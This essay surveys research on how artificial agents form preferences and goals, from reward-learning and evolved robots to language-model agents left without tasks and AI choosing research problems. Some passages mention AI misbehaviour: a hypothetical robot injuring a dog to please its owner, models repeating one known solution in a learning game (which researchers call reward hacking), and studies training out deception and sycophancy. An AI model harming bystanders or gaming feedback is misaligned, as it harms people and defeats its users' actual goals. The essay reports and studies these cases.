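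Another task involved three objects. Object A was worth either 1 or −1, C was worth the opposite, and B was always worth −0.5. The values of A and C swapped every 250 attempts in a life of 1,000. The network learned this pattern. A few attempts before a swap, it began giving negative rewards for choosing the object that was still best. This made the agent's choices more varied, so it adapted quickly when the swap came.

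Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour might say it had grown tired of its favourite object. Stigler and Becker would presumably answer that its tastes had never changed, because the same network computed the reward from a longer history.

The agent's interest in new places also passes the test, but only when the agent is considered alone. If somebody removed the invisible goal, the network would probably keep rewarding exploration, and the agent would keep exploring with nothing to find. But if new places became harmful and the researchers kept training the network, they would expect it to stop rewarding exploration. Curiosity is therefore a preference of the agent but only a means for the larger system that trains it. That system takes the task's reward and the range of tasks as given.

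This design also separates tastes from skills, which is hard to do in people. Zheng and colleagues gave the learned reward to new agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed. The reward still helped them learn, as it did agents that used a different learning algorithm. Passing on a trained policy instead worked better when the controls stayed the same, but it worked badly when they were reversed. An agent that inherits a preference must find its own way to satisfy it, which takes longer but works with a different body.

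### Preferences as habits

Some preferences look more like habits than rewards. For example, people settle on a side of the bed without ever scoring the two sides. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) tried to build an agent whose preference is not stored as a number anywhere. They define a preference as the strength of an agent's commitment to a choice, measured by how well the choice survives disturbances.

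Their simulated robot has two wheels, sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, and a controller with ten neurons. Each internal neuron has an activity level between 0 and 1. While that level is between 0.15 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.85, the strengths of the neuron's incoming connections stay fixed. When it is outside these ranges, the strengths change in whatever direction tends to bring it back.

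The researchers associated one range of each internal neuron with light A and the other with light B. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find controllers that approached the correct light while keeping their neurons in the ranges for that light. When both lights were present, the wrong one blinked.

After evolution, Iizuka and Di Paolo removed this cue and presented one agent with 100 pairs of steady lights. Once it had settled down, the agent approached the same kind of light many times in a row and switched preference four times during the run. If the researchers stopped the connections from changing, it kept its current preference for the rest of the run.

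In one test, light A disappeared while the agent was approaching it, leaving only light B. The agent ignored B in most trials, even though the evolutionary algorithm had selected agents for approaching a single light of either kind.

The strength of the agent's preference also varied. The researchers restarted the agent from saved moments in its life, with the lights in different positions. From some moments it went to the same light almost wherever the lights were, while from others its choice depended on their positions. Its surroundings also affected how often it switched preference. It averaged 1.16 switches per 100 pairs when the lights appeared in random positions, but only 0.25 when each new pair appeared in the same position relative to the agent.

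This is the best example so far of a preference that changes within one life, but it is unclear whether it passes the test. When the researchers turned off the rule that restores stability to the agent's neurons, the agent still went to A. This suggests that approaching A wasn't merely a means of keeping the neurons stable, even if we count their stability as the agent's older preference. But without the rule, the agent apparently couldn't acquire another preference.

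The results come from a single successful agent, whose attraction to B was less reliable than its attraction to A. Iizuka and Di Paolo acknowledge that they imposed the two comfortable ranges, so the agent only switches between goals they provided. They suggest building an agent whose own activity creates such ranges. That agent might form a preference its designers had not listed, although they would still have chosen the rule for changing its connections.

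In *How Many Robots Does It Take?*, McGregor, Mora McGinity and Griffiths hope that goals will emerge from dynamics like these. They describe creativity as a search for goals in changing surroundings, and doubt that a program which only follows rules could do this without a body or other agents to interact with. The Sussex agent and its surroundings are both software, which suggests that simple preferences don't require a physical body.

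### Values from a community

People also acquire many of their preferences from one another. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook propose that a robot could learn what people value and use that to work out new goals. The robot would estimate the value of a situation from its own motives, such as avoiding damage, and from social ones, such as empathy and a need for acceptance. It could then look for situations it has never experienced but expects to be valuable. For example, if its owner is always pleased to see a cake, the robot might predict that a cake would please her now and decide to bake one.

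Rolf and Crook's proposal includes no experiment, and they point out how it could go wrong. A robot that notices that a neighbour's barking dog annoys its owner might injure the dog to keep it quiet. The robot could learn the value of pleasing its owner long before it learned what else she cares about.

Baking the cake is a new goal, but it doesn't pass the test for a new preference. If the owner stops liking cakes and the robot notices, it will stop baking them, because it baked them only to please her.

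*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) describes how social influence could last longer. It draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children turn conversations into tools for thinking. For example, a parent tells a child how to do a puzzle. Later the child gives the same instructions aloud while working alone, and eventually thinks them silently. The child has built an internal model of the parent that still works when the parent is absent.

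The agent IMAGINE does something similar with goals. While it learns, a social partner describes what it has done, and IMAGINE combines parts of these descriptions into goals it has never achieved. If the partner has described it grasping a blue object and putting a green one on the table, it could set itself the goal of putting the blue one on the table. Colas and colleagues report that inventing goals led IMAGINE to interact more with objects and made it better at following new instructions.

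IMAGINE also learns to focus on what its partner talks about. If the partner talks about objects and their colours, most of the goals it invents will be about objects and colours. Colas and colleagues say that this passes on cultural biases. They suggest that future agents could learn from large language models, which absorb many human preferences from text. But they warn that a culture can also discourage exploration, as when support for the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth delayed acceptance of the better theory. They want agents to test what they have been taught and to be able to revise it and share their revisions.

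An inherited vocabulary mainly affects which goals an agent can think of, not how it ranks them. For its preferences to change, it would also have to internalise approval. Suppose the table robot learns to predict when its owner will praise it, and she praises it for moving the cube gently. If its reward is actual praise, it will eventually stop being gentle after she moves out. If its reward is the praise it predicts, and it stops updating the prediction, it will go on being gentle after she leaves. It would then have a preference for gentleness that no longer depended on her approval. The designer would have made this possible by using predicted praise as a reward, and the owner's reactions would have determined what the robot came to prefer.

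### Does it matter that something is always given?

None of these agents acquires its preferences from nothing. Simon's regress of "shoulds" has a counterpart in learning. Batali and Grundy point out that an agent needs some evaluation to guide its learning, so it can't have learned all of its evaluations.

Needing a given starting point is a less serious problem if an agent can come to prefer things that the starting point didn't contain. This happens in the hunger experiment, where the fitness measure counts only eating but the best agents also value water. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning during life worked against evolution in their simulated population until they made mating itself rewarding. People also find sex rewarding, and those who use contraception pursue it without the reproduction that explains why it became rewarding. They don't usually feel that this makes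 the preference any less their own.

A robot's preferences seem to be its own even if its designer caused them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan imagined a lion that comes into existence by accident, identical to an ordinary lion but without ancestors. As McGregor and colleagues recount, it is tempting to say that this lion's heart has no function, since evolution never selected it for pumping blood. Mark Bickhard objects that a system's history can't be part of how it works now. His point seems right for preferences, because an accidental copy of the Sussex agent would chase the same light just as persistently as the original. The agent's history may matter for praise or blame, but not for whether it has the preference.

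So the regress rules out only an agent that chooses every one of its preferences, which people can't do either.

Two other differences between robots and people matter more. One is how little the robots can come to prefer. The Sussex agent has two options, whereas a child can grow up to care about cricket, tax law or moths. The other is that whoever trains a robot may keep correcting it. Natural selection can't reach into an adult's brain and remove a love of moths because it has produced no grandchildren. An engineer can retrain a robot whenever its new preference stops serving the old measure, and a preference that exists only until the next round of training is less independent than most human ones. (There may be good reasons to retrain it anyway.)

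### When is a new preference interesting?

An engineer could give a robot a new preference every morning by drawing a reward function at random, but few people would find these preferences interesting. The robot might prefer a cube to be exactly 13.7 cm from the edge of the table one day and a bell to be upside down the next.

An interesting preference may need to lead to further goals. Suppose the robot comes to like the sound of the bell. It might try hitting the bell with the cube, then vary the rhythm, then find out what sound the television makes. The agent that liked opening boxes also benefited because it was ready to eat when food appeared. By contrast, the Sussex agent's attraction to light A leads only to more visits to light A.

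Counting goals isn't enough, though, because somebody who loves counting floor tiles can aim for 1,000 tiles, then 1,001, and never run out. The goals would have to differ in ways that somebody could learn from, like the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. A preference that meets this requirement can still be bad. For example, a taste for burglary leads to many varied goals, such as picking locks, disabling alarms and finding out when people are on holiday.

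Another possible requirement is that others come to share the preference. This would exclude the cube at 13.7 cm and provide some evidence that the preference isn't just a fault in one robot. But popularity is easy to produce. A manufacturer could copy one reward function into a million robots overnight, and slot machines attract many players. Sharing also can't be necessary, since a mathematician may spend decades on a fascinating problem before anyone else sees the point of it.

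When other people come to share a robot's preference, this is better evidence that the preference is interesting if they try the thing for themselves, could easily give it up, and keep finding new things to do with it. If the owner of a robot that likes a bell starts tapping out rhythms for it to answer, and its answers give her ideas for harder ones, its preference has become interesting to her. Her neighbours may still prefer a robot that sits quietly and pushes a cube.

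## What do language-model agents choose to do when no task is set?

An engineer who wants a robot to have interests that people could share might start with what people have written. People often write about what fascinates or bores them, so a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, may have learned roughly what people find interesting. Nobody has managed to put that into a formula. Some researchers ask a language model to pick tasks for another agent to practise. Others build language-model agents, programs in which the model repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result, and study what they do when given no task.

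### Discarding the dull tasks

A robot that seeks learning progress can waste years on trivial variations of what it already knows. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. The team included Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, the inventors of novelty search. They had come to think that simple formulas for novelty or progress would always miss part of what makes a task worth learning, and proposed asking a language model instead. OMNI works like this:

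1. Test the agent regularly on every task, and keep two running averages of its success rate on each. One average reacts more slowly than the other.
2. Use the gap between the two averages as a measure of learning progress, with extra weight for tasks at which the agent rarely succeeds. Tasks with more progress get a higher chance of being next.
3. Show a language model what the agent can already do, and ask which of the other tasks are interesting.
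4. Multiply the weight of every dull task by 0.001, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the table robot can already ring the bell once and is making progress on three other tasks. Based on learning progress, ringing the bell twice has a weight of 0.6, putting the cube on the television 0.3 and spinning the cube 0.1. If the language model labels ringing the bell twice as dull, that task's weight falls to 0.0006. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the robot spends about 0.15% of its practice on ringing the bell twice, 75% on the television task and 25% on spinning the cube.

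Zhang and colleagues tested this in the game Crafter with GPT-3, then a leading model. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 dull ones, such as collecting exactly seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
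|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 |

The agent with the language model also learned more of the dull tasks, presumably because an agent that can make a pickaxe has had a lot of practice collecting wood.

GPT-3 did almost as well as a filter built by the researchers, who knew which tasks they had added as dull ones. But this is a fairly easy test of whether a model can identify what people find interesting, much easier than judging which research problems deserve attention. GPT-3 mostly had to recognise that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one. In other versions, the dull tasks were combinations or synonyms of the interesting ones, and the method still worked. The prompt also included examples of good choices and the stated aim of learning "as many interestingly different skills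 as possible". The preference for variety therefore came partly from the prompt, and GPT-3 picked out which tasks were different.

Another version of OMNI has no fixed list of tasks. Instead, GPT-4 proposes tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen, such as slicing a potato, and writes code that checks whether the agent has succeeded. The system can therefore evaluate the agent on goals that no designer listed, as long as code can detect success.

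### Predicting progress without constant tests

OMNI has to keep testing the agent on every task, which becomes impractical when there are many thousands. An agent could instead update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but it would then miss improvements that carry over from one goal to another. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, have the agent's own language model learn to predict how likely the agent is to achieve each goal. If C_t(g) is the predicted chance of success at goal g after t updates, the learning progress is

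|C_t(g) − C_{t−N}(g)|

where N is the number of updates between the two predictions.

The language model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, so an attempt at one goal also changes the predictions for others like it. Suppose the table robot practises pushing the cube to the left, and the predicted chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The prediction for pushing it to the right might rise from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the robot hasn't tried that yet. If the prediction for ringing the bell stays at 0.1, the robot's progress on the three goals is 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and it uses these values to choose among them.

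Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a small text world with hidden families of related goals. Their agent mastered all of them. Earlier methods did this only when an expert had sorted the goals into groups beforehand. MAGELLAN also predicted the agent's ability at goals it had never seen, so the agent adapted faster when the researchers introduced new ones.

This greatly reduces the work of estimating learning progress, but it doesn't filter out dull goals. If rearranging silverware kept producing progress, MAGELLAN would keep recommending it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) criticises other recent systems for keeping the standard fixed too. In SENSEI, for instance, what counts as interesting is decided before exploration begins. Language-model agents can set themselves subgoals within a task, but the paper argues that they should eventually formulate the problem as well, including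 their own measure of success.

### Six potions and no assignment

OMNI assumes that language models have absorbed human interests, but its experiments don't compare a model's choices with people's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with a game about alchemy. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to make, then chooses two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills only if the recipe is right. A blind guess works about 8% of the time for a two-ingredient potion and 4% for a four-ingredient one. Some recipes help the player work out others.

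Players first had 12 practice turns with assigned potions, then 144 turns on which they could choose any potion. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the first six. The 175 human players earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so their choices were largely up to them.

The researchers turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B are general models. The fifth, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments to make it imitate people. The table gives averages. "Variety" is the entropy of a player's choices, which is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

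| | People | Gemini | GPT-5 | Claude | Qwen | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on free turns | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Success in the test on the six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Repeated the previous potion | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

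People's choices were about as varied as if they had chosen evenly among five potions. They gradually learned recipes, and many then cycled through the potions as if rehearsing. They also tested ingredients in a systematic order about 13 times each on average, much more often than any of the models did.

In a typical run, GPT-5 found one potion it could make and kept making it. It succeeded on every free turn but scored one sixth in the test, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, always the first on the list, and usually didn't find its recipe. Gemini came closest to people and learned nearly all the recipes, but its runs were too similar to match the range of human scores.

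Molinaro and colleagues describe the pattern in GPT-5 and Qwen as reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That seems a little harsh. The instructions describe a game in which players create potions, and GPT-5 created one nearly every time. Nobody told it that learning the other recipes mattered. But nobody told the people either, and most of them learned several anyway. (They knew they were in a psychology experiment, so some may have guessed that learning was the point.)

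The differences persisted through several changes to the set-up. When GPT-5 was asked to reason step by step, its success rose to 99%, but it repeated the previous potion 98% of the time. Telling models to act like university students in a study didn't help much. Gemini cycled through all the potions about ten times per run, compared with twice for people. GPT-5.4 played through a web page like the one the human players had used, but still repeated its previous choice 84% of the time and succeeded on only 27% of turns. Claude's success rose from 7% to 45% when the potions were replaced with acrobatic moves, though it still rarely changed goals.

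A second game tested how long people and models stick with a goal. Players chose a type of sea animal, tried to fill a net with it, and lost their progress if they switched to another. People tend to persist too long. Gemini and Qwen persisted about as much as people, GPT-5 persisted more, and Centaur gave up too easily. Claude abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs. Gemini may have been trained on the public data from the original human experiment, which could explain its likeness to people.

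These results don't refute OMNI, because a model can know what people would find interesting without choosing it for itself. GPT-5 might well have named "learn a different recipe" as the interesting option if asked. But the student instructions come closer to asking for human preferences, and they didn't elicit them. The four general models all date from 2025, and Gemini's choices were already much closer to people's than the other models' were.

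### Calculators and philosophy

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small model, to propose its own tasks, solve them by writing code and save notes in a file for later runs. When given no task, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers.

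Nachkov and colleagues think it chose these because they are common in the model's training text. If so, learning interests from text has a problem, because what people write about most often is an imperfect guide to what they enjoy. Beginners' exercises are common because teachers set them, and few programmers would write a leap-year checker for fun.

The agent also repeated itself, sometimes because it hadn't recorded that it had finished a task. Recording the task, the action and the outcome together made its later choices more varied. It explored the files around it only if the prompt encouraged this, and then it often kept rereading the same ones. When a person asked for something more novel, the next task improved, but the agent didn't save the advice.

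Larger models do more surprising things. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent started a project, such as an improved ant-inspired algorithm. In four, it ran experiments on itself. One of these agents predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and studied why. In the other seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature.

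GPT-5 pursued projects in all three of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 pursued philosophy in all three. Szeider sees these as stable tendencies that probably reflect the models' training and design. But the settings allowed little randomness, so the same model given the same prompt should behave similarly anyway. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", but the agent had nothing to explore except its own notes and an operator who mostly waited for questions, which left the agent itself as one of the few subjects readily available.

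### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island has raised platforms, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent reads the position of every object as text, and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. If it throws the rock hard enough, the impact creates new cubes.

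Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours on identical copies of the island. Every hour, the island returned to its original state and the agent started a new conversation but kept its files. It recorded what had happened in one file and what it had learned in another. Nobody assigned a task or intervened.

The agents soon began stacking cubes, climbing, and laying out letters, spirals and constellations on the ground. They used the ring as a basketball hoop and the cubes as bowling pins. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, one in the second hour and another in the thirtieth. One agent threw the ring into the sea by mistake and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Another never climbed anything, and drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat to go with it. Some agents also rested, answering each prompt to continue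 with a single full stop.

Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with four signatures of play from earlier theories:

- Self-made rules. One agent decided to travel round a monument by hopping along a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground.
- Repetition with variation. The same agent began with throwing and catching one cube, and over many hours added heights, timing rules and more objects.
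- Make-believe. An agent laid out twelve cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, went and stood where the hour hand should be.
- Goals pursued for their own sake and held lightly. An agent took a last walk through cubes that had scattered by accident, knowing that the island would soon reset.

The first signature fits Bernard Suits's view of games as deliberately inefficient, since the agent could have walked round the monument. The last signature is harder to establish. Cloos and colleagues' best example is an agent that believed it had juggled two cubes for 50 cycles. It then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, while a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. It had been grabbing the cubes back almost as soon as it let go. The agent cancelled the record, set a stricter rule for what counted as a catch and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It could have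 kept the record, since nobody was checking, so it seems to have been pursuing juggling and not just a high number. It may also have been following an instruction in its memory file to correct any belief it had disproved.

A language model searched the records for episodes with at least one of these signatures and found 495 in the thirteen runs, or about 38 per agent. Its instructions were to count only episodes in which the agent did something on the island, not ones where it only talked. But twelve cubes look like a sailboat mainly because the agent calls them one, so it would be useful to know how many of the episodes human judges would accept.

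### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the experienced agents four tasks, with one hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. They compared the results with those of thirteen agents that used the same model but had no notes.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-cube towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
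| Agents that failed to throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | more than half |
| Tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

The model hadn't changed, so the improvement had to come from the notes. To check this, the researchers searched one agent's files and deleted every mention of using the rock to make cubes. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, the most it could build with the original twelve cubes. Its results on the other tasks stayed the same.

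Some notes harmed the agents' performance. One agent had written that placing cubes on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position. It built poor towers until the researchers removed this belief. The agent that drew figures had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. It never again tried jumping onto a platform in the right way, even when a later task required it. Because the agents rarely deleted anything, an early mistake could affect all their later work.

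Six agents discovered a throwing technique that the designers didn't know was possible. The island's code gives a thrown object the velocity

v = s·d + 6u + 0.35b

where s is the chosen speed, d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up and b is the velocity of the agent's body. A cube therefore goes higher if the agent throws it on the way up in a jump. One agent noticed that such a throw had reached a height of 32.2, about six units more than it expected, and suspected that the cube had picked up the speed of its body. It reasoned that throwing on the way down should then make the cube go less high. A throw from the ground had reached 19.6, and the throw on the way down reached 16.3, although the agent released it from higher up. When the researchers deleted this technique from the agent's notes, the time it needed to throw a cube onto the Spire rose from one minute to 19.

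The designers hadn't asked for this rule. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had added it when it turned their description of the island into code.

These tests show that the agents learned from their time on the island, but not that playing was a better way to learn than other uses of that time, because the comparison agents had spent no time there. A fairer comparison would use an agent that spent thirty hours measuring the island systematically or practising assigned tasks.

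### Were the goals the agents' own?

Nobody told the agents to build towers or play, but they read a file called SOUL.md that contained the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The file also described them as loving to explore and learn. An agent that explores in varied ways after reading this may just be following instructions.

Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description probably wasn't what made the other agents stack cubes and draw patterns. But they measured the range by checking the agents' notes against a fixed list of activities, which could miss a change in how often the agents played or how inventive they were. The search for episodes of play also didn't include these five runs.

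The five agents also kept the memory files, which came with instructions to record techniques and hypotheses, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that has to fill in such a file has a reason to run experiments, even if no one has described it as curious.

The agents also needed prompting to keep going. They often ended their turn as if they had finished, and each time an outer program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." In earlier trials without the hourly fresh start, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Stopping so often might suggest that the agents had little interest in what they were doing, but it may also be a work habit, since a coding assistant normally finishes a job and waits for its user. The outer program's message helps explain why the agents kept acting, but not why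 they chose towers or constellations, since it mentions neither.

Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6, all with SOUL.md, and these agents had a much narrower range of activities than those in the main experiment. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The search for play found about 15 episodes per run for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Kimi, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.7. So a file that calls an agent curious isn't enough to produce the wider range. However, each model was used with its own company's coding assistant, which may account for some of the difference.

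Three Claude models of different sizes ran in the same assistant, which makes them easier to compare. Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, the smallest, on each signature of play. This could mean that larger models are more inclined to play, or only that they are better at it. The scoring counted only actions with a visible result, so an agent that tried to build something but kept dropping the cubes would have got little credit.

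### Preferences from human text

If Opus 4.7's inclination to play didn't come from the file, the obvious candidates are human text and the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain what they saw, because the island didn't exist during training and the agents learned things there that helped them later.

They are right about the techniques, because an agent could not have learned from any text how high a cube would go on this island if the agent threw it during a jump. But their reply is about what the agents learned. The agents' preferences could still have come from text, just as a tourist can get the idea of climbing mountains from a magazine and then discover an unmarked path up one.

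Many of the activities look borrowed from people. The agents played basketball and bowling, spelled their name, and built a sundial, a Christmas tree and the constellation Orion. Nothing on the island makes Orion a better arrangement of cubes than any other, but people care about Orion, and the model was trained on their writing. So the agents' preferences were given in the same sense as an imitating robot's, although nobody had chosen Orion for them.

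All thirteen agents started with the same model, files and island, so human text doesn't explain why they differed. Small accidents early on led the agents to write different notes, which then influenced what each one did next. The clearest case is the agent that drew figures. At the start of each hour, it read a list of the shapes it had already made and looked for one that was missing. It may have taken up drawing partly because it wrongly believed it couldn't climb.

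That would make drawing a substitute for climbing, at least at first. To find out whether it had become more than that, someone could correct the note about jumping and give the agent another thirty hours with no task. If the agent climbed the Spire and stopped drawing, then drawing was only something to do on the ground, but coming back down to draw another figure would be stronger evidence of a preference of its own.

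## Can current AI tell which research problems are worth solving?

A scientist who picks the wrong problem can lose years, while little depends on whether an agent on an island arranges its cubes as an anchor or a sailboat. AI now solves many research problems that people have posed, including some that had gone unsolved for decades. Choosing a problem is a different ability and is much harder to test.

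### An old problem that AI solved

Suppose a company wants to connect some villages by cable as cheaply as possible, and knows what each link would cost. The cheapest network that connects them all is a minimum spanning tree. If linking A to B costs 2, B to C costs 3 and A to C costs 5, the company should build the first two links. It can reject the third because A and C are already connected by links that each cost no more than 5.

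Otakar Borůvka published a method for this in 1926, and *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the improvements since then. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan found an algorithm whose average work grows in proportion to the number of links. No algorithm can beat that by more than a constant factor, because it has to look at nearly every cost. But their algorithm makes random choices, and unlucky ones can slow it down. Computer scientists wanted a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, that would guarantee the same speed on every network. Bernard Chazelle came extremely close in 2000, but *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs*, written soon afterwards, still lists the question as open.

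Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song answered it in November 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

The algorithm alternates between two steps, Find and Project. In the Find step, it lists each village's cheapest links to a number of different neighbours. It then picks a small set of villages, called portals, that includes at least one from every full list. In the Project step, it replaces a link between two villages with a link between their portals, which makes the network smaller. Suppose the link from A to B costs 9, A can reach its portal P for 4, and B can reach its portal Q for 6. If the smaller network already connects P to Q without using any link above 9, then A can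 also reach B through P and Q without one, so the company can reject the link from A to B.

The first version was of little practical use. A few days later, Eriksson worked out an explicit guarantee of at most 944 comparisons per link, or 944 million for a million links. A method from 1956 needs only the comparisons used to sort the costs, which number at most about 19 million for the same network. Zadeh, who used ChatGPT and Codex to develop the arguments, reduced Eriksson's guarantee to less than 5.824 comparisons per link and proved that some large networks need more than 1.641. These figures count only comparisons between costs.

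So people wanted this result to learn whether randomness was really necessary, not because cable companies were waiting for it. They had been asking for decades before the model existed. Even a model that picked the problem from a list of open questions would have relied on people's judgement, because people wrote the list.

The same is true of other recent AI proofs. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. (For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.) Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs of this on the same day in November 2026. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls the result the year's most important in his field so far. He had written in Computational Complexity's *Another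 Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he once hoped AI would fill in the details of his proofs, and had not imagined that it would soon find the proofs itself.

Solving a problem can also leave people with a new one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the AI's proof badly written and its central construction bizarre, and she still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural one. She has a reason to look for that proof because she cares about more than correctness, whereas a program that judged proofs only by whether they are correct would have none.

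### When people supply the score

AI agents can also do well at research that has no single right answer, if somebody gives them a way to measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user who is wrong. For each test of a fault, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

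(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases and training raised this to 70%, the agents had closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across several tests, which is higher when the same total gain is spread evenly. Closing half the gap on each of two tests gives 0.5, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other gives 0.3.

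Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Their best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how well it worked, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts at each fault.

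A second comparison is more informative about choosing what to try. In 30 new runs, the agents had to start from one of the human ideas, though they could abandon it later. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. So once the target was fixed, the agents didn't seem to need an expert to suggest a promising method. Similarly, in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

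But people had decided that deception and sycophancy were worth reducing, and had built the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve when a fault is new or rare and nobody has written a test for it. A test can also fail to measure what matters about a problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact and concludes that the scores agents were told to raise often failed to capture the intent of the task, a failure that somebody who cared about the original problem had to notice.

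### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. It had derived most of the questions from real proposals by people. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored Claude's proposals from 1 to 5.

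Four researchers read each proposal. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the set-up allowed a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with each other preferred the same one.

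| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

Before any filtering, the experts agreed little more than the 50% of the time expected by chance. Discussion didn't help overall, but it seemed to help researchers who felt strongly confident. The final test includes only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The 77% is an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

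The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. This may be no better than guessing, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would score about 60% on average on a test of this size. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and it rose by the same amount in a version where the model scored one proposal at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain their low scores.

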